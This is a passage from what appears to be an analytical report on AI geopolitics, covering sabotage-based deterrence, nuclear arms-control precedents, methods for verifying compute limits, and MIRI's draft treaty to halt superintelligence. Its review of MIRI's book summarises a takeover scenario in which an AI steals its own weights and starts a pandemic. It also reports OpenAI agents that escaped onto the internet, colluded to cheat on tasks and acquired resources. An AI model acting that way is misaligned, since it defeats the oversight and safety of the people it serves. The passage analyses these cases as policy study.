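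Governments may also deliberately mislead each other. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will conceal both its strengths and its weaknesses in AI. Suppose that, in the worked example, China believes the main American project is a year away but sees a one-in-four chance of a secret project only three months from completion. The chance that at least one of them finishes within six months rises from 25% to about 44%, and China strikes. China would strike even if it put the chance of a secret project at just over one in nine.

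Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to premature attacks, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, and they propose transparency as the remedy. MIRI finds the argument circular because a state needs transparency to know when to threaten an attack, but MAIM relies on the threat to obtain transparency. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could begin with spying and add inspections as they come to see the benefit. This is possible, but each side would have to rely on its spies until the inspections exist, so the objection still applies in the early years of the regime.

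Visibility also conflicts with nonproliferation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a regime based on sabotage needs AI companies to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists, yet open enough for rival states to watch and disrupt them. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM would have reason to oppose the highest level of security. It is hard to see how a company could stop criminals from stealing its weights while leaving foreign intelligence agencies a way in, particularly as AI makes small groups better at hacking.

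### Escalation to war

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made the best-known criticism in a commentary soon after the paper appeared, and Mazarr restates it in his later essay. He writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Each side would watch the other with growing paranoia, he argues, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

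Cyberattacks carry a similar danger. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war, and the United States could encourage that choice by promising severe retaliation. In the worked example, raising the harm from retaliation from 30 to 60 lowers China's threshold from nine months to four and a half, and at 80 China never gains by striking. Fear of escalation therefore makes an attack less likely, but it also makes the threat of one less believable.

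The RAND critics also called MAIM "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that sabotage is self-defence. They say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence itself, and that without an agreed escalation ladder states would attack with less warning. This is a fair defence of discussing escalation in advance. But preparing attacks may make leaders more willing to launch them, and nobody has shown which effect would be larger.

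Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that unfounded fears of a first strike could still make states quick to act in a crisis. A secret cyberattack might also leave one side confident of winning because it did not know its systems were compromised. The objection about escalation still holds, most strongly for the upper rungs of the ladder.

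### Delay, dispersal and hidden projects

Sabotage may only slow a determined rival. MIRI notes that developers can restore an earlier saved copy of a model. It also notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects, but both keep making progress.

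Rehman and his colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage is weak because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project, because it forces the targeted state to spend money on protection and discourages the riskiest methods. They hope only to hold off superintelligence for some years while states build a more stable arrangement, and repeated delays might be enough for that. But to deter a state that would accept delays, its rivals would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, which brings back the danger of war.

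Wildeford and Delaney also point out that states might move AI development underground or spread it across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project against sabotage in the near term would take much time and effort and make it much less competitive. Their argument is stronger today, because the largest training runs still need enormous data centres. That could change if more developers learn to match their rivals with far less compute, as DeepSeek did with R1.

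MIRI would put the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Spies and satellites could monitor those activities more easily, and an attacker would have time to act. But banning them would prevent most frontier AI development, including the useful kinds, so the ban would be closer to a treaty to halt superintelligence than to MAIM.

### The incentive to strike early

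Arnold also describes a spiral of preemption. If one side believes the other will attack as soon as it sees a breakthrough, it may attack first. The other side knows this, so it has a reason to attack even earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the ladder slows the spiral, because a minor act of sabotage shows how seriously a state takes the danger and leaves time to negotiate.

The ladder helps less when the opportunity to attack is about to disappear. Suppose China expects the United States to harden its project within six months, so that a later strike would fail three times in five and China's loss from it would be 90 instead of 50. China's expected loss from waiting is then 45 + 55*p*, and it strikes if it thinks superintelligence is less than 33 months away. Without the hardening, it would wait until its estimate fell below nine months.

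This is why the paper advises states not to harden their projects. The two countries would be better off if both followed this advice, but each would be safer from sabotage if it hardened its own projects without the other noticing. Companies also want to protect expensive data centres from criminals and accidents, and a rival could mistake ordinary security for preparation against sabotage. This objection has received a weaker answer than any of the others.

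### Strikes and resilience in 2026

*AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports that Iran deliberately targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that debris from a drone damaged another in Bahrain. Iran also threatened a $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates but did not attack it. The attacks showed that cheap drones can endanger very expensive buildings, but they offer little evidence about whether one nuclear power would attack another's territory.

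In late August Jacob Stokes of CNAS argued that American agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify military strikes on Chinese data centres, according to a South China Morning Post story quoted by the blogger ludditus in *Look who wants to start another war!*. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards, records wide criticism of the proposal as reckless. Stokes's own report for CNAS (2026) offers a reason for caution, saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance.

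Some critics of MAIM reject its first step for the same reason. Rendall and colleagues report that James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If he is right, a state that falls behind keeps its deterrent and has no need to strike. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country could impose its will. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments cannot base their security on the hope that automated research will disappoint when most leading AI companies are planning for such research.

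Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, reverses much of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would watch foreign AI closely, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its infrastructure and society to withstand AI-enabled attacks. It would also harden and disperse its data centres. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) similarly puts avoiding disaster ahead of winning or slowing the race.

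The two strategies differ most on hardening, and the worked example gives some support to each. Once the American project is hard to sabotage, China loses 90 by striking, whether now or later, and attacks only if it thinks superintelligence is less than about four months away. While the hardening is still under way, China attacks if it thinks superintelligence is less than 33 months away. Hardening may therefore be safer than staying vulnerable once it is complete, but a state that announces it before finishing could provoke the attack it fears. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) proposes cooperation as the main alternative to racing and adds only "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures".

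## Nuclear precedents and the checking of compliance

A government that limits its own AI wants to know that its rival is doing the same. Even a standoff based on threats of sabotage requires each side to see what the other is building. States have faced this problem since 1945 with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and their successes and failures are the main evidence on whether an agreement on AI could work.

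### Four earlier attempts

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand them to a new United Nations authority if every other country gave up the right to build its own. Bernard Baruch, an adviser to President Truman, presented the plan. The United States would give up its bombs only once inspections were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison recall that the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the plan outright. Three years later the Soviet Union had its own bomb. The plan would have frozen the Soviet Union in second place while the United States still held the weapon, and China might take the same view of an American proposal to freeze AI.

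The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was less ambitious. It let five states keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, while the others promised not to acquire any and received help with civilian nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that promise. As *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains, each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors measure the material, check the layout of buildings and keep them under surveillance. The agency carries out about 3,000 such activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

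The IAEA has been better at tracking declared material than at finding secret sites. Iraq, a party to the NPT, hid much of its nuclear programme until the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then gained wider powers to visit undeclared sites, but it still often learns of violations from national spy agencies. It also depends on governments to punish violators. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

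The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the two strongest powers, the United States and the Soviet Union, to destroy all their land-based missiles of intermediate range. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The banned SS-20 missile looked just like the permitted SS-25 from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured the neutrons from their warheads.

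The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that the convention probably still made these weapons much less important in world affairs, since hardly any state will claim to have them and scientists cannot admit to working on them. But a ban that only discourages open violations would do little to reassure a government that fears a secret superintelligence project.

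Even verified agreements can collapse for political reasons. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* notes that the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

### Why proof of compliance is hard to give

States seldom agree to stop arms races, even though these races cost both sides money and often leave neither any safer. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, which unrestricted inspections could remove. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse such inspections because the access that proves compliance can also show an enemy where their defences are weak. An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of inspection can reassure one side without endangering the other.

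Invented numbers can illustrate their model. Suppose an agreement is worth 20 to a state, successful secret arming would leave it 40 better off than punishment would, and an attempt costs 2. If the attempt has a 25% chance of succeeding before the other side can respond, the state gains 0.25 × 40 − 2 = 8 on average. It loses the 20 if the attempt succeeds, because its new weapons then become known, or if the attempt fails and inspectors notice. If *d* is the chance that they notice, the expected loss is 20 × (0.25 + 0.75*d*), which exceeds 8 once *d* is above 20%. If faster technology raises the chance of success to 50%, the gain rises to 18 and *d* must be above 80% to deter the attempt.

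Now suppose that inspections with more than a 60% chance of detecting a violation would also reveal enough to make an attack tempting. An agreement on the slower technology can then work with any *d* between 20% and 60%, but an agreement on the faster one is impossible.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations, covering arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies could count them. They failed to limit aircraft, because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors could have watched the factories, but Britain feared they would also discover how little war material it had.

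Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The security office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 war.

The INF Treaty shows that careful design can make inspections less intrusive. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them on its own soil. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would identify banned missiles without revealing the details of others.

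Satellite images can show a data centre but not whether its work is civilian or military. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how mixing civilian and military uses affects cooperation. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies their work to AI and places AI between missile silos, which are easy to identify, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons.

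Daley also expects better monitoring to make some of these problems worse. An AI system that can spot a forbidden training run in power records can also work out how a laboratory schedules its experiments, so the inspected state will want to share less. The resulting doubt helps domestic opponents of the agreement demand stricter inspections, which increases the fear of spying. Something similar happened in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a full nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

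Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that verification is the wrong place to start, because both sides must first be open to a deal. This is true of the United States and China, but each government's openness depends partly on whether it thinks the other could cheat. Politics can also change suddenly. According to the New Books Network, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) finds that a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between enemies.

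### An IAEA or a CERN for AI

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, with the power to inspect and audit the largest projects. That October Kissinger and Allison proposed that Presidents Biden and Xi discuss AI arms control in person and appoint a group of American and Chinese scientists to advise them. Formal negotiations would follow, leading eventually to an agency comparable to the IAEA.

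They did not want to copy the nuclear era wholesale. They compared calls to pause or abolish AI to the failed plans of the 1940s, and wrote that no great power had ever given up a technology that a competitor might use to threaten its survival. Perhaps the nearest exception is President Nixon's decision in 1969 to end the American biological weapons programme, but the United States still had nuclear weapons.

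*Genesis* (2024), which Kissinger wrote with Eric Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, appeared a year after his death. It warns of a severe security dilemma in the months before the first superintelligence, when each side would fear that the other was about to succeed. Much of the book is more philosophical and is about how people could teach machines the unwritten norms of human life, with little detail on inspection.

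A "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, would do the most advanced research itself on behalf of its members, whereas the IAEA inspects work that other people do. If the members gave up their own frontier projects, they would have no reason to race each other, and safety researchers would have one place to work. But someone would still have to check that no member kept a secret project at home. CERN also publishes its results, which would be reckless for a laboratory working on superintelligence. A joint laboratory with a monopoly would resemble the authority in the Baruch Plan and would need at least as much trust.

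The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in several ways:

- **The object of inspection.** Nuclear inspectors follow uranium and plutonium, which they can weigh. AI is digital, and no instrument can yet measure whether a model is dangerous as reliably as a neutron detector could identify an SS-20.
- **Ownership.** Governments built the bomb, but private companies build frontier models, and their trade secrets are at stake along with state secrets.
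- **Speed.** The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules of 1997 still largely work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI to change every six to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their methods.
- **Staff.** IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.
- **The parties.** The NPT asks most of countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would have to restrain the two leaders, as the INF Treaty did.

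The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* raises another difficulty with Kissinger and Allison's plan: Washington would be asking Beijing to help control the spread of AI while using export controls against China.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 33 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. They found that states in two-party treaties nearly always inspected each other, while almost half the inspection arrangements in larger treaties used an organisation's staff. For a broad AI treaty, they recommend a new body modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the chemical weapons ban. Any party to that ban can demand a short-notice inspection of any site, but none ever has. The researchers therefore want suspicious data to trigger AI inspections automatically, so that no government has to accuse another.

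### The places a violation could hide

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of inspectors into two parts. The owners of large computing clusters would declare what they own and what they run on it, and inspectors would check that these declarations are accurate and that the declared work is allowed. Inspectors would also look for undeclared work, either in known data centres or on hidden chips. A cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected, so even perfect monitoring of known data centres won't prevent cheating if inspectors can't find hidden chips.

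Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate layers of checks. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. The paper considers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, because checks on smaller ones would intrude on far more people and need much greater precision.

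### Chip registers and location checks

A register lists every advanced chip, its owner and its location. New chips are fairly easy to register because so few factories can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, propose tracking each chip from the factory through packaging to an approved data centre, and stopping production at any factory that inspectors cannot monitor. Inspectors would visit random samples of chips to confirm that they were at their registered locations. Most of this needs only political agreement, though China's own chip factories would also have to admit inspectors.

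Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to identify corporate owners for 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but roughly a million would remain unaccounted for.

A chip can also help prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This gives a rough location without an on-site inspection. However, anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so today's chips probably need better protection before rival governments could rely on this method.

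A full register would show a rival how much computing power a country has and where to bomb that computing power. Baker and colleagues think states could accept this risk, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The risk would be harder to accept if threats to sabotage data centres became normal.

### Inspecting data centres and finding hidden ones

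At a declared data centre, inspectors can count the chips, compare them with the register, look for concealed rooms and install sealed cameras. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds visits to AI developers and to chip factories, where inspectors would check how many chips are made. States could adopt these old techniques quickly, but inspections would expose the building's layout and equipment, and perhaps military work on the same site. Host countries have long limited what nuclear inspectors see by escorting them.

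How easily an undeclared data centre can be found depends mostly on its size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* studied sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates and found that satellite images sometimes contradicted company announcements. A cluster of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and has unusually large cooling equipment for the size of its building. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a computer program searching satellite images found every data centre above that size but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

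These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 of these chips would take about four years to repeat the training of Grok 4, and 100,000 would take about five months. A hidden project could therefore be a minor concern or a serious rival, depending on its size.

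Inspectors could also use electricity records to search for hidden computing clusters. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates how many buildings in the United States use enough power to disguise a small cluster, and how many of them inspectors would have to visit. If one hidden site lies among 1,000 candidates, inspectors must visit 950 at random for a 95% chance of finding it. If a project is spread over ten of the candidates, about 260 visits give the same chance of finding at least one, provided that inspectors recognise what they see. Splitting a cluster therefore makes each part less conspicuous but gives inspectors more chances to find one. Detailed power records for a whole country would reveal a lot about its industry and armed forces, whereas satellites reveal little that a rival cannot already see.

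### Proving what the chips computed

Counting chips does not show what they are used for. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to find out, which differ mainly in precision and in how soon they could be ready.

The most exact way to check compliance is to have each chip sign a record of the code and data it used. Some chips already have the basic features for this, including a feature that lets two parties run an agreed test on secret data without showing it to each other. Britain's AISI has tried this with Anthropic. But a determined government could probably defeat today's versions. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip that had a high security certification. Replacing four million insecure H100s would cost about $120 billion.

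Devices separate from the chips let inspectors check compliance without relying on the chips' own records. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors check whether the sample fits the declared work. Engineers could add some taps to existing data centres, but the best versions would require chip makers to change the hardware in their products.

A simpler method uses sensors that measure power use or heat to estimate how much work the chips did. Inspectors then compare this estimate with what the owner declared. If a cluster did 600,000 chip-days of work in a month and the owner's records explain only 450,000, inspectors need an explanation for the remaining quarter. Violations smaller than the measurement error could go undetected.

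Inspectors can use sensors and also re-run parts of a developer's work. The developer first takes a digital fingerprint of its training records, so that it cannot change them later, and inspectors then repeat randomly chosen segments on their own computers. If 1% of the segments are false, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes such a design, which could also distinguish training a model from running it. The design is still a proposal, and many parts need extensive work, according to *If you can't trust then verify*.

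All these methods could expose a company's most valuable secrets, its model weights and algorithms. One answer is a small computing centre that both sides guard. The inspecting country supplies the machines and makes sure nobody tampers with them, while the inspected country controls everything that leaves the building and lets out little more than a pass or a fail. Daley warns that a rival collecting even these brief results over years could work out how often a laboratory trains new models.

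Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could verify AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues think cheats could probably get round the technical layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress. Both judgments can be true, but the effort has to begin well before anyone signs an agreement that depends on it.

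### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

Human sources, including spies and whistleblowers, can reveal any kind of violation, even a hidden data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that they would take less than a year to put in place. An American financial regulator already pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests similar rewards for AI whistleblowers, along with asylum for them and their families.

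Large secret projects are vulnerable to whistleblowers. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each member of a secret project that size had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one did so would be 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. A government could lower both figures by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely, and AI may soon let it run such a project with very few people.

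Whistleblowers need to disclose only the violation, so a well-run programme exposes few other secrets. Spying is less selective, but states do it anyway, and Cold War treaties protected some of it by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's satellites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on governments for most of its intelligence and expects the United States and China each to reach its own conclusions. This provides a second assessment of compliance, but smaller countries would have to trust either the United States or China.

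### Limits on research

Because algorithms keep improving, a limit on computing power alone would weaken every year. Some proposals would therefore restrict research itself, which is much harder to observe. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, and he knows of no reliable way to find such small clusters. But researchers need more computing power to learn whether an idea works at full scale, and few people, perhaps tens of thousands, can advance the frontier.

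Scher lists 28 possible measures. Resident inspectors could work inside AI companies, as they have in American nuclear power plants since 1978. Software could read a company's code and report only suspected violations. Inspectors could also examine large training runs for unfamiliar methods. Someone could still make a discovery in secret but could not use it on any monitored cluster.

States could start interviewing staff and collecting signed declarations from them almost immediately, but automatic checks on code and chips still need a lot of development. Limits on research are the most intrusive to verify. The checks could expose unpublished ideas, and a government could misuse them to spy on scientists or suppress legitimate work. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Once AI can do the research, a cheater will need hidden chips but few human experts.

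### The odds of catching a hidden cluster

Several imperfect checks can be strong together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the chip register, power records, whistleblowers and foreign spies each have a 40% chance of finding a given hidden cluster within a year. If the checks are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.6⁴, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 87%.

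The four checks are unlikely to be fully independent. A government that puts unregistered chips on a secure military base with its own power supply and carefully chosen staff may defeat all four at once. In the table, a certain share of hidden clusters is assumed to be concealed this well. Each check still finds 40% of all hidden clusters, so it must find more than 40% of the rest.

| Share of clusters that every check misses | Chance that one check finds any other cluster | Caught by four checks | Caught by eight checks | Penalty needed to deter cheating |
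|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 87% | 98% | 34 |
| 20% | 50% | 75% | 80% | 40 |
| 40% | 67% | 59% | 60% | 51 |
| 60% | 100% | 40% | 40% | 75 |

When 40% of clusters escape every check, doubling the number of checks raises the chance of detection by only one percentage point. One new method that can find well-hidden sites would help more than several that look for the same signs as before. The last column gives the penalty that would cancel the 30-point gain from cheating in the prisoner's dilemma when four checks are in use.

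Daley points out that a government gets no warning if it discovers a forbidden model only after its rival has trained and copied it. A 75% chance of detection within a year equates to only about a 44% chance within five months, the time 100,000 hidden H100s would need to repeat the training of Grok 4. If inspectors could also detect the roughly four months of construction beforehand, their chance would rise to about 65%.

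## A treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

The most sweeping proposed agreement between states would stop work towards superintelligence everywhere until researchers know how to build it safely. Its best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They made their case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025. Two months later, four of their colleagues published a draft treaty.

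### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about future machines that would outdo every human at almost every mental task, and not about today's AI. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for Lawfare, lays out their reasoning, which runs roughly like this:

1. Unless governments intervene, companies will eventually build superintelligence. Some executives say they intend to, the profits could be huge, AI may automate the research, and no law of physics reserves intelligence for brains.
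2. The builders will not understand what they have built. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, but nobody can read those numbers and predict its behaviour, just as parents cannot predict a child's behaviour from its DNA.
3. A system trained to succeed will act as if it wants things. A chess engine has no feelings, yet it protects its queen and sets traps because this helps it win.
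4. It will probably want the wrong things. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, and they ended up craving ice cream. An AI trained to be helpful could also acquire strange goals that show only in new situations.
5. A superintelligence with such goals would have little use for people and would defeat them. It could think thousands of times faster than they do and copy itself in minutes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the fight to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army.
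6. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but the first failure with a superintelligence could kill everyone.

If all this is true, a careful American company that built superintelligence would bring about the same disaster as a reckless Chinese one. A lead would therefore be worth nothing, and a halt would have to cover every country. Amodei also fears losing control of AI, but he rejects a halt because he believes careful developers can make the technology safe.

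### What the reviewers dispute

Kraus accepts that AI could cause human extinction but thinks the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what would happen before anyone built one.

On alignment, he doubts the comparison with evolution, because no engineer supervised evolution, paused it to run tests or changed its course. He also thinks that AI systems in the near future might be clever enough to help with alignment research and still be safe to use. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people cannot tell right solutions from wrong ones. The second claim seems too strong, because researchers can test many of the smaller steps, even if they may not be able to judge a complete plan to control a superintelligence.

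Kraus also argues that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's scenario, an AI called Sable steals its own weights and starts a pandemic, but better security at AI companies and biology laboratories could stop it at either point. Other AI systems could watch for signs of plotting, and there might be billions of capable agents with reason to resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents that nobody knows how to steer could collude against people, though this reply works only if alignment is as hard as they believe.

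Kraus finds the world around Sable implausible too. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing and no government meaningfully regulates AI. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, which he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). By then outside evaluators were working inside Anthropic, so the alarm that Kraus expected had come. But Congress had not passed a law to slow frontier AI, which fits the claim in the book that humanity responds badly to shocks.

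The hardest disagreement to settle is about whether AI can be made safe gradually. Kraus thinks developers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that tests on an AI too weak to kill everyone are weak evidence about one that can, just as tests on Earth cannot guarantee that a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Kraus objects that they never explain why the change from one to the other should be so abrupt. Automated AI research is one possible reason, because it could leave very little time between generations.

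Other reviewers were less specific. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, also complained that the book does not fully explain some of its premises, and found it less coherent than the authors' earlier writing. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) dismissed both the book's technology and its geopolitics. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but called it a chore to read. The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* recalls asking MIRI what it offered that other safety groups did not. MIRI answered "moral clarity", but he felt uncertain and confused, like most people in the field.

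In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) pointed to the OpenAI agents that escaped onto the internet and worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These incidents support the claim that training can produce aims developers never intended. They are much weaker evidence that such an AI would win against humans, since people found the agents and shut them down.

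The case for a treaty does not require being nearly certain of catastrophe, as the authors are. Someone who saw a 50% chance of a bad answer to each of Kraus's three questions would put the chance of catastrophe at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. MIRI's treaty drafters use a similar figure, writing that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10% and that nuclear regulators take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. A risk of that size justifies a treaty only if the treaty would reduce the risk by more than it adds in new dangers.

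### The limits on training and chips

MIRI put an early text online with the book, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and warned readers, "We are not policy experts." Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta published the fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025, and it appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

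The United States and China would lead the coalition. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. Each could also veto decisions by the technical body that runs the treaty day to day. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but the rest of the world carried on, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues therefore want nearly every state to join.

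The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce such a system, so the parties would limit compute and treat any unauthorised work beyond the limits as an attempt to build one.

| Activity | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
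| Training a model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping up to 16 H100-equivalents together | No monitoring |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only at a declared and monitored site |

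The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Companies would still own their chips and could keep running existing models if inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Otherwise, the companies would have to switch the chips off. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit, although an appendix to the same draft allows up to two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s.

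### A past training run and a small laboratory

DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1, according to Scher and colleagues. That is four times the treaty's limit, so nobody could lawfully repeat the run. DeepSeek could keep offering R1 to customers, but it could use no more than 10²³ FLOP to improve it, a fortieth of the original amount.

Suppose a university laboratory has three servers in one building, each with eight H100s. Its 24 chips exceed the limit of 16, so the laboratory would have to declare them and might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. If it sold one server, it could keep the other two without monitoring. It would still need approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP.

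The table shows how long different clusters would take to reach the limits. It uses the draft's assumption that the chips run at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Training run | 16 H100s | 24 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins | 7.3 days | 4.9 days | Under 2 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins | 2 years | 16 months | Under 3 hours |
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the size of R1 | 8 years | 5.3 years | 11 hours |

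The limit on unmonitored chips supports the limit on training, because someone cheating with 16 unmonitored chips would need two years to reach the banned level. Large data centres are a bigger problem. A government that expelled the inspectors from one could pass the training limit within hours, though superintelligence would presumably take far more training. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving the chips in existence may let a country break out of the treaty too quickly. If the parties destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft keeps both so that people can go on using today's AI, and because they thought governments would accept a milder treaty more readily.

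### Better algorithms and the ban on research

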